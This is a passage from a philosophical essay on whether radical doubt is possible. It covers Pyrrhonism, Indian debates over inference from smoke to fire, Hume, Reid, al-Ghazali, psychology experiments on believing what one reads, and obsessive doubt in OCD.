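Grgić rejects a premise that Burnyeat and Frede share, that the skeptic must either have beliefs or lack them and ought to be able to say which. Philosophers introduced the notion of belief to explain human action, and they disagree about what it is. Whether a Pyrrhonian believes that it is day is therefore itself a non-evident matter, and she can suspend judgment about it as she does about others. We can explain her eating by her hunger, and her refusal of the tyrant by the customs she grew up with. She neither accepts nor denies premises 2 and 3 as descriptions of what she does, so the Stoic argument cannot rely on them against her.

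This reading fits Sextus's remark that his critics misunderstand him when they suppose that he lives by philosophical reasoning. But Grgić concedes that it would be difficult to show that a person can live on something other than belief, and doubts that Sextus was trying to. On this view, appearances are only what the skeptic cannot reject. They do not guide her choices, so they still do not help the hungry woman with the forbidden sandwich decide what to do. Machuca also objects that an explanation of the skeptic's conduct must include suspension of judgment, because it is the reason she has only appearances to go by. And the skeptic's refusal to answer settles the matter only for her, since a neighbor who sees her step around the well every morning can still ask whether she believes that it is there.

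## Does steady action prove that a doubt is not real?

The Nyāya philosophers of classical India thought that the neighbor had no need to ask. In their view, if a woman steps around the well every morning, she does not doubt that it is there, whatever she may say. Nyāya, whose name means critical inquiry, was a school of logic and theory of knowledge that took the everyday world to be real. The Stoics had argued that a person without beliefs could not act. The Nyāya philosophers began from the fact that doubters do act, regularly and predictably, and concluded that they did not really doubt. They called this conflict between professed doubt and action *svakriyā-vyāghāta*, the contradiction of one's own action. Their main example was the inference from smoke to fire.

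### How anyone could know that smoke means fire

You see smoke on a hill and infer that there is a fire. The inference is good only if there is fire wherever there is smoke, a relation that Nyāya writers called pervasion. The reverse does not hold, because fire gives off smoke only when the fuel is damp. Someone who had only seen damp wood burn might miss that condition and infer smoke from every fire. How do you know that you have not missed a similar condition when you infer fire from smoke?

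The Cārvākas, materialists who denied God and an afterlife, argued that you cannot know that smoke always comes with fire. Their own books are mostly lost, and the best-known account of the argument comes from an opponent, Mādhava, whose fourteenth-century survey of the philosophical schools appears in English in Cowell's *The Sarva-Darsana-Samgraha* (1882). Perception tells you only about what your senses are in contact with, so it can't cover past and future smoke. Inference would need another universal connection, or pervasion, to support it, and that would need another, without end. Testimony depends on inference too, since you have to work out what a speaker's words mean. You could try to rule out hidden conditions, like the damp fuel that fire needs to produce smoke, but some conditions may be impossible to perceive, and then you could not perceive their absence either.

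Mādhava has an objector ask why intelligent people think of fire as soon as they see smoke, and why people who want fruit set off for the river when someone tells them there is fruit on the bank. The Cārvāka replies that the step from smoke to fire comes from earlier perceptions or is a mistake, and that it turns out well only by accident, as when someone recovers after using a charm. The first part of this reply is plausible, because a habit could explain the behavior without any knowledge of a universal connection. It is harder to believe that the success is accidental, since smoke has led people to fire much more reliably than charms have cured them. But inferring a real connection from that record requires the kind of inference that the Cārvāka rejects.

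Mādhava ridiculed the Cārvākas and may have exaggerated their views. Kania (2022), in *How Do the Cārvākas/Lokāyatas Fit into Udayana's Statement of Universal Worship?*, says Mādhava's chapter on them has limited reliability as evidence and translates two older fragments that present their views differently. The Cārvāka Purandara wrote that his school also accepted the inferences everyone makes in ordinary life, and rejected only those that leave "the worldly path", such as proofs of heaven or the soul. Udbhaṭa, who wrote around 800, made a similar distinction. A Cārvāka who held this view could infer fire from smoke without contradicting his doubts. The charge of practical contradiction applies only to those who doubt all inference, as the Cārvākas do in Mādhava's account.

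### Vātsyāyana on checking the checks

The appeal to everyday action is much older than the dispute about smoke. In the second century, the Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna raised a regress against anyone who claims to have sources of knowledge, such as perception and inference. If you need a source to know anything, you need another to know that the first is a good one, and so on. Vātsyāyana, who around 400 CE wrote the oldest surviving commentary on the school's founding text, answered that if there were such a regress, everyday activity and conversation would stop, and they do not. People recognize that they know one thing by seeing it and another by hearing about it, and on that basis they pursue wealth, pleasure and even liberation from rebirth.

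This shows that people do not complete an endless series of checks before they act. Nāgārjuna could agree and still ask what entitles them to stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy*, the Nyāya answer is that we may treat what we seem to perceive or infer as true until someone reasonably challenges it. We can then identify the source of the belief or see whether acting on it succeeds. For example, if you doubt whether the liquid in front of you is water, you can drink some and see whether it quenches your thirst. You do not then have to prove that drinking is a good test unless someone gives you a reason to doubt that too.

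So Vātsyāyana's appeal to action needs a rule about who has to prove what. The rule prevents the regress because most beliefs face no reasonable challenge. If the rule is rejected, everyday life shows only that people are satisfied with less than the skeptic demands. The later debate was largely about whether the rule is legitimate.

### Udayana's verse and Śrīharṣa's parody

The eleventh-century Nyāya philosopher Udayana summed up his reply to the Cārvāka in a couplet. To paraphrase, he held that there is inference if there is doubt, and all the more if there is none, and that doubt goes only as far as contradiction, with suppositional reasoning as its limit.

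The first half is an argument that doubting all inference refutes itself. The Cārvāka worries that smoke may occur without fire at some future time or in some unobserved place. But nobody perceives future times or unobserved places, so he can know of them only through inference. If he has no such worry, nothing prevents him from inferring. Ganeri (2001), in *Philosophy in Classical India*, points out that this is not Hume's argument, because Udayana holds that the general doubt about induction defeats itself, not the attempt to justify induction. Udayana's argument works against someone who asserts that there are unobserved places. It is weaker against someone who says only that there might be some, for all we know, or who borrows the belief in them from Udayana for the sake of argument.

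Suppositional reasoning, in the second half, means assuming a rival view is true and showing that something unacceptable follows. If smoke could arise without fire, it would come from something else or from nothing, and a person who really thought so would have no reason to light a fire whenever she wanted smoke. Nyāya philosophers thought such reasoning removed the doubt, so that many observed fires could count as evidence for the connection between smoke and fire. They did not think the reasoning itself proved that connection.

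This reasoning seems to start another regress, because it also relies on general connections that someone could doubt. Udayana replied that the regress ends where doubting would contradict the doubter's own actions. In *The Sarva-Darsana-Samgraha*, Buddhists, who were outside his school, also use this rule to dismiss the idea that an effect might arise without a cause, since supposing this would stop all activity.

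Śrīharṣa, a twelfth-century poet and philosopher, quoted the couplet back "with the words ever so slightly altered". He wrote, again in paraphrase, that if there is contradiction, there is doubt, and if there is no contradiction, there is doubt all the more. Since contradiction itself includes doubt, he asked how suppositional reasoning can be the limit of doubt.

*A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 4* (Dasgupta, 1949) prints the two couplets together, and their Sanskrit is almost the same. Śrīharṣa replaced the opening, so his verse moves from contradiction to doubt, whereas Udayana's moves from doubt to inference. He also replaced the last word, *mataḥ* ("held to be"), with *kutaḥ* ("how?"). He kept everything in between, but the new opening changes its meaning. After Udayana's opening, *na cec chaṅkā tatastarām* means "if there is no doubt, all the more so". After Śrīharṣa's, the pause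 falls earlier, and the same words mean "if not, doubt all the more".

Śrīharṣa's joke had a serious argument behind it, which is that an action can contradict a doubt only if the doubt exists. If Udayana finds a contradiction, he has therefore found a doubt, and if he finds none, nothing stops people from doubting. Śrīharṣa also pointed out that suppositional reasoning can be fallacious. Someone who relies on a piece of it has to know that it is sound, and if its soundness depends on another general connection, the regress continues.

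He also explained what someone might doubt about smoke. Something in fire that nobody can perceive might be the real cause of smoke, or there might be a special kind of smoke, with a different cause, that nobody has come across yet. Not having seen such a thing counts against it only if we would have seen it if it existed.

### Gaṅgeśa on fire, food and speech

Gaṅgeśa, the most influential of the later Nyāya philosophers, answered Śrīharṣa in the fourteenth century. He wrote that "when there is doubt, there is no regular pattern of behavior" (translation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa*, 2020), and that when there is a regular pattern, there is no doubt. If you light a fire every time you want smoke, you cannot at the same time doubt that fire causes smoke. Nor can you doubt that food relieves hunger if you eat whenever you are hungry, or that words convey your thoughts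 if you speak whenever you want someone to understand you. The last case applies to the skeptic, who can present an argument only by relying on words to mean what they have meant before.

Gaṅgeśa thought that Śrīharṣa had misunderstood the word "contradiction". Śrīharṣa took it to mean an opposition between two things that cannot occur together, which would itself be a general connection and open to doubt. Gaṅgeśa meant only that the doubter's behavior keeps the doubt from arising. On this reading, the regress stops when the person has no more doubts, so nobody has to establish a further general truth to stop it. This also answers the parody. If lighting the fire shows that the doubt was never there, then the contradiction is between what the skeptic does and what she says, and it does not require a real doubt. According to Dasgupta, the later philosopher Vyāsa-tīrtha objected that Śrīharṣa's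 verse makes sense even if "contradiction" has the meaning Gaṅgeśa preferred. Vyāsa-tīrtha was right about the verse, but Gaṅgeśa's answer does not depend on what Śrīharṣa meant.

The absence of doubt mattered more to Gaṅgeśa than it would have to Descartes, who asked whether his beliefs were justified. In Gaṅgeśa's theory, you know that smoke comes with fire if you have observed them together and neither know of nor suspect a counterexample. A doubt can therefore deprive you of knowledge you would otherwise have. If your conduct shows that you have no such doubt, it removes one obstacle to your knowing, as well as showing that you are insincere in claiming to doubt.

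This makes it sound as if people could gain knowledge by being incurious. Gaṅgeśa's theory avoids that result because it also requires that the belief come from a source that yields truth. He also accepted that some doubts are reasonable. If you see an upright shape in the distance that could be a person or a tree stump, you should look for arms or branches before you decide. Ganeri explains that Gaṅgeśa was targeting doubt that has no such basis and doesn't affect what the doubter does. You might put yourself into a state of doubting that fire causes smoke, but if you went on lighting fires as before, the state would be "inoperative", and nobody would need to take it seriously.

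### Confidence and preference

Gaṅgeśa's argument depends on the premise that doubt disrupts regular behavior, and this is often false. Suppose you want smoke, and your credence is 0.6 that lighting the logs will produce it and 0.1 that pouring water on them will. You can't think of anything else to try. If the two take the same effort, you should light the logs every night, as long as your credences stay the same. You would then expect smoke on 60 percent of nights. If you expressed your doubt by lighting the logs on six nights out of ten and pouring water on the other four, you would expect smoke on only 40 percent. So a person with considerable doubt has good reason to act the same way every time.

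Your behavior shows that you think fire is a better bet than water. Your credence in fire could even be below one half, as long as everything else looked worse. Mādhava's chapter on the Cārvākas contains a good example, in a passage about whether to give up pleasures because pains come with them. Farmers sow rice every year even though wild animals may eat it, and each year they may reasonably doubt that they will get a full harvest.

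Dasgupta noticed this gap in the debate. In his account, Śrīharṣa would not trust suppositional reasoning because doubts might remain, Udayana thought such pessimism would put an end to all action, and neither considered "the middle course of probability", on which people act without taking the inference as proved. Other Indian philosophers did consider probability. Dasgupta reports that Jayanta, an earlier Nyāya philosopher, described suppositional reasoning as weakening one alternative and so making the other more probable. According to *The Lokayata, Nastika and Carvāka*, the Cārvākas held that generalizations are only probable and gain some support when experience bears them out. Someone with that view could light a fire every evening without any practical contradiction.

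A critic could improve Gaṅgeśa's argument by considering whether people act without hesitation, not just how regularly they act. Indian writers often spoke of *unhesitating* action, which is better evidence of confidence. If you put the chance of smoke at only 0.6 and hated mosquito bites, you would probably take a net as well. If you go into the forest at dusk without one, even though it would have been easy to bring, you are probably much more confident than that. We can learn how strongly people believe something from the precautions they skip and how much they are willing to risk. This evidence is imperfect, because people also skip precautions out of laziness or habit.

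Probability helps a skeptic who says only that we lack certainty about smoke, but that person is hardly a radical skeptic. Someone who accepts Hume's argument, however, cannot say that even her credence of 0.6 is justified. She may still have that credence, and if she acts on it, her behavior is evidence that she does. A critic can then fairly say that she considers fire a better way than water to get smoke. She could admit this and still deny that she has any justification for thinking so.

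### Belief and truth

Even a person with no doubt can be wrong. Someone who ties on the same charm at the first sign of every fever may be as confident as the person who lights the fire. In a better example from Gaṅgeśa, a person could confirm hundreds of times that iron scratches things made of earth, yet iron does not scratch diamonds. Until people came across a diamond, they could have relied on the generalization without hesitation, but their steady conduct would not have been evidence against the exception. Gaṅgeśa conceded that in general we cannot rule out such a counterexample, but held that we can have knowledge anyway.

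The Nyāya philosophers argued that if we often get what we want by acting on our beliefs, those beliefs are probably true. Such success is much better evidence than the mere fact that we act, and it can distinguish the fire from the charm if someone keeps track of the fevers. But the argument relies on an inference from past success to a general connection between success and truth, so it cannot persuade someone who doubts all inference. Ganeri accepts this limit in his account of Gaṅgeśa. A victim of Descartes's demon could have perfectly coherent beliefs and act on them consistently, yet nearly all of them would be false, because their truth also depends on what the world is like.

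Vyāsa-tīrtha, who belonged to a dualist school that rejected Śrīharṣa's kind of view, used the absence of doubt differently. Most Nyāya arguments were meant to show how we get rid of doubts about smoke and fire. Vyāsa-tīrtha observed that we usually have no such doubts. Real doubts come up only occasionally, not in an unbroken series, so we need suppositional reasoning only occasionally and the regress cannot develop.

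He supported this by asking where a constant doubt would come from. If doubts about everything arose in us spontaneously, we would doubt our own hands and feet, and we would also doubt our doubts, so they would have no force. If other people have to raise the doubts, those people must suggest an alternative, such as another cause of smoke. If that cause were perceptible, someone would have perceived it. If it were imperceptible, the skeptic would have no proof that it exists. Charles Peirce made a related complaint about pretended doubt in the nineteenth century.

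This describes how people think more accurately than Gaṅgeśa's claim about regular behavior. The farmer does not doubt the harvest all day, but he might begin to when he sees tracks in the field. Vyāsa-tīrtha's answer to the hidden cause is less successful. A special kind of smoke might be perceptible but so rare that nobody has come across it, as diamonds once were. And if a cause cannot be perceived, the lack of proof that it exists does not show that it doesn't. He can claim at most that a bare possibility gives us no reason to give up a belief we already hold. A skeptic who thinks believers must rule out every such possibility will disagree, and how often people doubt cannot settle that dispute.

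The charge of insincerity is weaker against Śrīharṣa than these exchanges suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śrīharṣa* explains that he used his opponents' own standards of inquiry to undermine their theories. He accepted that we assume a varied world exists for everyday purposes, and denied only that we can establish that it is ultimately real. He could therefore light a fire to get smoke without contradicting his arguments. Vyāsa-tīrtha found a more damaging inconsistency in Śrīharṣa's use of inference. On the usual though disputed reading, Śrīharṣa wanted to clear the way for monism, the doctrine that only consciousness is ultimately real, which monists found in scripture. But interpreting scripture requires inference. Śrīharṣa could say that he had only borrowed inference from his opponents to refute them, but he needed it himself to read the texts on which his own doctrine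 relied.

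## Is the human mind able to doubt everything?

Vyāsa-tīrtha thought that real doubts come up only occasionally. That describes people who are not trying to doubt, and someone who deliberately tried might doubt much more. A few philosophers have tried and described the result. Psychologists have tested the related question of whether a person can understand a statement without accepting it, and doctors treat people whose doubts persist against their will.

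### Hume in the study and at dinner

Hume's best-known report comes near the end of the first book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He writes that his skeptical arguments have so heated his brain that he is "ready to reject all belief and reasoning", and no opinion seems more probable to him than any other. He asks where he is and what he is. He finds that nature relieves him of this state when reason cannot. He dines, plays backgammon and talks with his friends, and when he thinks of returning to his speculations three or four hours later, they seem "cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous".

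In section 12 of the *Enquiry*, Hume argues that skeptical arguments may be hard to refute in a lecture room, but they lose their force once the skeptic leaves and has to act. If everyone consistently accepted these arguments, people would stop talking and acting, and would eventually starve. Hume saw little danger of this because he thought human nature was too strong for skeptical principles to overcome.

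The *Treatise* also explains why the doubt fades. Suppose you add up a long bill and feel almost sure of the total. You sometimes make mistakes, so you should be a little less sure. But your estimate of how often you make mistakes could also be wrong, so you should lower your confidence again, and so on until none is left. The argument is doubtful, since you might have overestimated your mistakes as easily as underestimated them. Hume believed it, but noticed that nobody's confidence collapses this way. He thought this was because people can follow the first correction or two easily, while later ones strain their attention, and strained thoughts produce little conviction. He concluded that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thinking, and that we can't stop judging any more than we can stop breathing.

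Hume explains why we keep our beliefs, and on a common reading his explanation has no bearing on whether we should. Smith disagrees in *Hume on Belief and Vindicatory Explanations*, arguing that in some central cases Hume's explanation of how someone came to hold a belief also vindicates the belief. On either reading, the psychological claim is that skeptical doubt lasts only as long as a person makes the effort to concentrate on it. Someone with more stamina or fewer social distractions than Hume might keep it up for longer.

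Hume's testimony also leaves it unclear how far his doubt went even at its height. He said he was *ready* to reject all belief, which is weaker than saying he had rejected it. Nothing he wrote suggests that he stopped believing, for example, that the chair he was presumably sitting on would hold him.

### Reid on the senses and reason

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume, doubted that anyone could get even that far. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he wrote that perception carries his belief along as irresistibly as the earth carries his body, and that a skeptic who struggles against this does so in vain. Reid had trusted his senses for years before he learned enough logic to doubt them. He expected that if he now resolved to stop trusting them, he would break his nose against a post, step into a gutter, and end up in a madhouse.

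Reid also asked why a skeptic who distrusts the senses because of an argument should trust reason, which produced the argument. Reason and perception "came both out of the same shop", and a maker who had supplied one faulty article might well have supplied another. Reid meant God, but he could have made the same point about any common origin.

A skeptic might answer that reason has a better record because we use it to correct the senses, but we also use the senses to correct our reasoning, as when we count the coins and find that we added them up wrongly. Reid's argument is therefore a good reply to people who doubt the cup on the table but feel sure of the closure principle. It does not apply to someone who distrusts both faculties, and Reid admitted that he had nothing to say to a thorough and consistent skeptic.

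His argument does suggest why such skeptics are rare. Anyone who reaches universal doubt by reasoning has to trust reason while doing so. Whether someone can then stop trusting it, and go on without it, is a separate question, and at least one philosopher reported having done it.

### Al-Ghazali's two months

The Persian theologian Abu Hamid al-Ghazali (1058–1111) describes his skeptical crisis in *Deliverance from Error*, which he wrote late in life. He was looking for knowledge as secure as his knowledge that ten is more than three. If someone denied this and turned a stick into a snake to prove it, he would wonder how the trick was done, but he would not doubt the arithmetic.

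The senses did not meet this standard. A shadow looks still, yet an hour later it has moved. A star looks as small as a coin, although astronomers can prove that it is larger than the earth. Al-Ghazali fell back on truths of reason, but then it occurred to him that he had also trusted his senses until reason corrected them. Perhaps a higher judge would correct reason in the same way, and its absence so far did not show that it could not exist. Dreams made this more plausible, because a dreamer is convinced of things that turn out on waking to have no basis. He looked for a proof that would remove the doubt, but any proof would have to start from the first principles he was doubting.

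He says that this "disease" lasted about two months, during which he was a skeptic in fact, though he did not profess skepticism. He credits his recovery to a light that God cast into his breast, rather than to argument, and writes that he could then trust the necessary truths of reason again.

This is better evidence than Hume's that deep doubt can last, and that it can extend to reason. But al-Ghazali was writing many years later, in a book that leads the reader toward Sufi mysticism, and a crisis that no argument could cure suited his purpose. His standard was also certainty. Someone who loses all certainty can still think it very likely that there is bread in the kitchen, and al-Ghazali doesn't mention going hungry during the crisis. He also kept reasoning, since he noticed that any proof would need premises and concluded that no proof could help him. He seems to have spent two months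 unable to trust reason fully, but this doesn't show that he had no beliefs.

### Does understanding a statement mean accepting it?

Reports like these depend on how well people can observe and remember their own minds. Experiments could help with one part of the problem, which is whether people can understand a statement without accepting it, as they must to suspend judgment about it. Descartes thought we can, because we first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought we accept every idea as we understand it and can reject it only afterward. If Spinoza was right, a skeptic listening to the radio would believe each statement on hearing it and then have to reject it.

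Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, looked for a way to tell the two theories apart. Given enough time, both kinds of mind would reach the same beliefs. If rejection is an extra step, though, interrupting people should make them mistake false statements for true ones, but not the reverse.

In the first experiment, 35 students read 28 statements, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", that supposedly defined Hopi words. The words were nonsense, so the students could not use what they already knew. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen for three seconds. On some trials, a tone sounded three quarters of a second after the word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Later, the students saw the statements again as questions and tried to say which had been true.

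| | Correct without interruption | Correct with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 55% | 58% |
| False statements | 55% | 35% |

The interruption impaired only judgments of the false statements, as Spinoza's theory predicts. A second experiment used videos of smiling men, some of whom were supposedly pretending to be happy. Interruption lowered correct answers about the pretenders from 65 to 35 percent, and it made no difference whether the students learned that a smile was false before or after they saw it. Gilbert and colleagues took this as evidence that people cannot protect themselves by deciding in advance to disbelieve.

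Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then tested whether the effect carries over to decisions, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports in which black text was true and red text was false. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other look more excusable. Half also had to watch for the digit 5 among numbers crossing the screen. According to a summary on the website Read the Sequences, these distracted judges recommended 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. The undistracted judges recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively.

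### What later experiments found

Psychologists soon found statements that did not fit this pattern. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov (2005) noticed that learning that a twyrin is *not* a doctor tells you almost nothing. They compared descriptions that are uninformative when false, such as "this person walks barefoot to work", with informative ones, such as "this person is liberal". Gilbert's pattern appeared only with the uninformative kind. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what’s true or false?* explains that people who learn that "Amy is liberal" is false can remember that she is conservative. Background knowledge also matters, and even distracted people quickly reject the claim that soft soap is edible. *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) reports a replication in which people mistook false statements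 for true more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible. When the statements were implausible, people more often mistook true ones for false.

A more basic problem is that Gilbert's students may have been guessing. If a student remembers a statement but forgets whether it was true, "true" is a sensible guess, because most of what people tell us is true. Suppose that without interruption she remembers whether a statement was true or false 40 percent of the time and otherwise guesses evenly, so she gets 70 percent of both kinds right. Now suppose the interruption halves her memory for both kinds, to 20 percent, and in her uncertainty she guesses "true" five times out of eight. She still gets 70 percent of the true statements right (20 plus five eighths of 80), but only 50 percent of the false ones (20 plus three eighths of 80). Guessing can therefore produce the pattern Gilbert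 found even if students don't automatically accept what they read.

Gilbert and colleagues had considered whether guessing could explain their results. Their students mistakenly called statements they had never seen false (8 percent) more often than true (3 percent). But people may guess differently about a statement they recognize than about a new one. Gilbert's students had a button for statements that had come without a label, but none for labels they had forgotten. In *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, Street and Kingstone (2016) let some participants answer "unsure", and distraction then no longer increased the number of "true" answers.

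Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder addressed the problem with a statistical model that estimates memory and guessing separately. In 2013, they had participants read trivia attributed to three people, one always truthful, one always wrong and one right half the time. Participants who knew this in advance remembered truth and falsity equally well. The experiment involved no distraction, so they later added some. With trivia, distraction weakened memory for both truth and falsity. With the Hopi statements, the raw scores looked like Gilbert's, but once the model had removed the guesses, distraction had weakened only memory for truth, the reverse of what Spinoza's theory predicts.

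The largest of these studies, *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024), showed 208 people claims about invented brands, such as a jam made without additives. One group saw mostly claims with a "true" badge, and the other saw mostly claims with a "false" badge. This strongly affected how people guessed when they recognized a claim but didn't remember its badge. The estimated chance of guessing "true" was 66 percent in the first group and 26 percent in the second. Neither group's memory differed significantly between "true" and "false" badges.

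False information can still influence people who know that it is false. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, turned the crime reports into recordings in which one speaker read the true statements and another read the false ones. Half of the listeners also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir*. Listeners judged a criminal more harshly when the false statements made his crime look worse, and the effect was about as large without the counting task. Pantazi and colleagues concluded that people's bias toward believing what they hear is stronger than Gilbert had suggested. But their result also counts against Gilbert's explanation that people fail to reject false statements because they are distracted.

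Some philosophers still defend Spinoza's view. The article *Belief* argues, for example, that people who take in information while distracted later use it as a premise in their reasoning, as they would use a belief. That is a fair point about the prison sentences, where memory for labels is not the issue. On the whole, though, the evidence is now against the claim that understanding a statement *always* involves accepting it. People often assume that what they hear is true, especially when it is plausible and they have no reason to suspect the speaker, and they find it hard to discount a vivid story completely. But they can also hold a statement in mind without deciding whether it is true.

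These findings help the skeptic only a little, because the experiments used new statements about twyrins and jam, which nobody had any reason to believe beforehand. To doubt everything, a person would have to give up beliefs that are decades old and that experience renews with every step, and no experiment has tested whether anyone can do that.

### Doubt that will not go away

Hume and Reid emphasized that we cannot stop believing at will, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often find that they cannot stop doubting at will either. They have recurring, distressing thoughts and feel driven to relieve the distress by repeating some act, very often checking. About 3 percent of people have the disorder, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *The Role of Doubt in OCD*. In it, the psychiatrist Gerald Nestadt gives the example of patients who have to keep checking their front door.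 He thinks they have all the information they need but lack confidence in their own memory, attention and perception. Vazard (2019), in *(Un)reasonable doubt as affective experience*, similarly treats the doubt as a feeling of uncertainty that has gone wrong.

The philosophy paper *The Epistemic and Zetetic Irrationality of Incessant Checking in OCD* (2026) describes an imaginary but realistic case of a woman, Stella, who is afraid that she has HIV. She used a condom four months ago, remembers checking it twice, and has had nine negative tests since. Each result calms her for a few days at most. Then she wonders whether the laboratory made a mistake, whether the virus is still hiding, or whether someone is sabotaging the tests so that she never finds out. She cancels plans with friends and misses deadlines at work to research how accurate the tests are.

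The paper distinguishes two mistakes that Stella might be making. She might believe that the tenth test will finally give her certainty, which is false and irrational. Or she might know that it won't and take it anyway. In that case her beliefs are in order, and her mistake lies in how she conducts her inquiry, because she is pursuing a question she has no prospect of settling in the way she wants. Her doubt persists even though she judges further checking pointless, much as Hume's belief in the world persisted despite his arguments against it.

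Like the skeptical scenario of the vat, the sabotage theory predicts every result that Stella could get, so no further test could count against it. But her doubt is far from universal. She doesn't doubt that she has taken nine tests, that HIV exists, or that the articles she reads about false negatives mean what they appear to mean, and she needs those beliefs in order to worry. Someone who checks the front door twenty times may likewise never think about the windows. Obsessive doubts typically concern a few themes, such as contamination, causing harm, losing control or being a bad person.

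An experiment with healthy volunteers suggests how a doubt could remain this narrow. In 2003, Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had people repeatedly turn off and check the gas rings on a virtual stove. These people remembered the last check as accurately as others who had repeatedly checked light bulbs instead, but less vividly and with less confidence. So checking the stove can make a person less confident about the stove, which gives her a reason to check it again, without necessarily making her less confident about anything else.

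### One rule behind both kinds of doubt?

In *Why We Doubt*, Pinillos (2023) proposes that a single hidden mental rule makes us feel drawn to the skeptic's arguments, and that the same rule may also operate in OCD and conspiratorial thinking. He disagrees with Hume and Peirce, who thought that philosophical skepticism arises only in philosophical reflection.

According to the rule, you know something only if your main basis for believing it would have been different had the belief been false. Your main basis is whichever of your grounds does most to cause the belief. Suppose you believe that your car is where you parked it this morning because you remember parking it there. You would have the same memory if someone had stolen the car an hour ago, so the rule suggests that you don't know where it is. The same applies to the brain in a vat. You believe that you are not one because you seem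 to have hands, but you would also seem to have hands if you were one.

Pinillos thinks that we have such a rule because it is a cheap substitute for a calculation. Let *p* be the belief and *E* the evidence. By Bayes's rule, the probability of *p* after you learn *E* is

P(*p* | *E*) = P(*E* | *p*)P(*p*) / [P(*E* | *p*)P(*p*) + P(*E* | not-*p*)P(not-*p*)].

If *E* was certain to turn up even if *p* were false, then P(*E* | not-*p*) is 1. Since P(*E* | *p*) cannot be more than 1, P(*p* | *E*) cannot be higher than P(*p*), the probability you started with. So if you were not confident enough to know *p* before, this kind of evidence will not give you knowledge of it. The hidden rule leaves out the starting probability, which makes it quick to use but sometimes wrong. In *Précis of Why We Doubt* (2024), Pinillos says that the rule works well most of the time but fails in esoteric cases such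 as the vat. In that case, he argues, you were already confident of ordinary facts which entail that you are not a brain in a vat.

Pinillos devotes a chapter to OCD and lists seven features of the disorder that he thinks his model can explain. The rule fits part of Stella's case. If someone were sabotaging her tests, they would still have come back negative, so under the rule, she doesn't know that nobody is sabotaging them. But the rule does not directly support her main worry. If she had HIV, at least one of nine tests would almost certainly have been positive, so her basis for believing that she is healthy passes the rule's test. The rule also applies to everyone's beliefs on every subject, so by itself it cannot explain why Stella takes the idea of sabotage seriously when other people would laugh at it, or why she never wonders whether someone is tampering with her bank statements. Something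 else must determine which subjects she doubts, and anxiety is the obvious candidate.

Other philosophers question whether the rule explains even ordinary skeptical intuitions. Gonnerman and Waterman, in *Navigating Skepticism* (2024), find the proposal promising but say that it needs much more data. They set aside what Pinillos says about OCD and consider his evidence that skepticism comes naturally to people. That evidence includes experiments in which someone mentions a possible error, such as that a thief may have taken the car, and participants become less willing to say that the owner knows where it is. The first studies did not find this effect. Later ones did, but its size varied with the story and between cultures, and participants often still said that the owner knew, only with less confidence, which is far from denying that anyone knows anything. Gonnerman and Waterman want a model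 that predicts when skeptical arguments will move people and when they won't. The extension to OCD needs at least as much evidence, and Pinillos says only that the rule may be at work there.

Ichikawa (2025), in *Skeptical Doubt, Principal Bases, and Heuristics and Rational Norms*, raises an objection that more data of the same kind might not resolve. People have many grounds for most of their beliefs, and it is often unclear which is the main one, just as it can be unclear whether a student passed an exam mainly because she studied, knew the answers, or kept her concentration. You could say that your basis for believing you have hands is how things seem to you, or simply that you have hands, and the rule gives opposite verdicts in the two cases. If people already inclined to doubt tend to pick out a weaker basis, their doubt comes first and the rule's verdict follows from it.

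Ichikawa also points out that Pinillos counts only "discerning" doubts as skeptical, which excludes people who would deny knowledge in every case. His theory therefore does not cover a Pyrrhonian who suspends judgment about everything. Even if Pinillos is right about the rule, he has explained why people can come to doubt almost any single claim when someone draws their attention to the right possibility of error, but he has not shown that they can doubt all their beliefs at once.

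### Impossible, unstable or costly

A person might be able to doubt any one of her beliefs without being able to doubt all of them at once, just as she might be able to lift any box in a room but not all of them together. There is good evidence for the first ability, since Al-Ghazali came to doubt reason and Stella doubts nine laboratory results, but nobody has clearly demonstrated the second. When all of Hume's opinions looked equally improbable to him, he was considering them in general and could hardly have gone through them one by one. A belief is also partly a readiness to act and to be surprised, which doesn't disappear when someone is thinking about something else. Hume would have been astonished if the floor had given way under him, even at his most skeptical moment.

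That makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that anyone has doubted everything. Spinoza's theory, if true, would come closer to showing that it is impossible, because a person would have to accept each step of a skeptical argument in order to understand it. The later experiments have removed most of the support for that idea. The remaining claim is that ordinary people don't doubt everything even when they try as hard as they can, and a skeptic could reply that few of them have practiced.

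The evidence that radical doubt is unstable is much better. Hume's lasted until dinner and al-Ghazali's about two months, and neither man ended it by finding an answer. Doubt also disrupts daily life. Stella has lost working hours and time with friends to doubt about one question, and doubting food, stairs and other people's words would disrupt her life far more. This disruption probably contributes to the instability, since hunger and appointments draw a person's attention back to the things she was trying to doubt. It doesn't end every doubt, however, since OCD persists despite it.

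Those who say that we "cannot" doubt everything can therefore show, at most, that we cannot keep doubting everything. A radical skeptic whose thesis is about justification can agree, because a belief gains no support by returning after a period of doubt. Hume had set his skeptical arguments aside without answering them, and his doubts returned too. He wrote that once he tired of amusement and company, he felt naturally inclined to take up philosophy again.

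## Does a doubt need grounds and fixed points of its own?

Hume's doubts came back whenever he returned to philosophy. The American philosopher Charles Peirce thought that nobody can produce a real doubt just by deciding to raise one. Ludwig Wittgenstein later argued that a doubt about everything would not be a doubt. If either is right, the universal skeptic has not managed to doubt in the first place, which is a worse problem than being unable to keep up a doubt.

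### Peirce on doubts that exist only on paper

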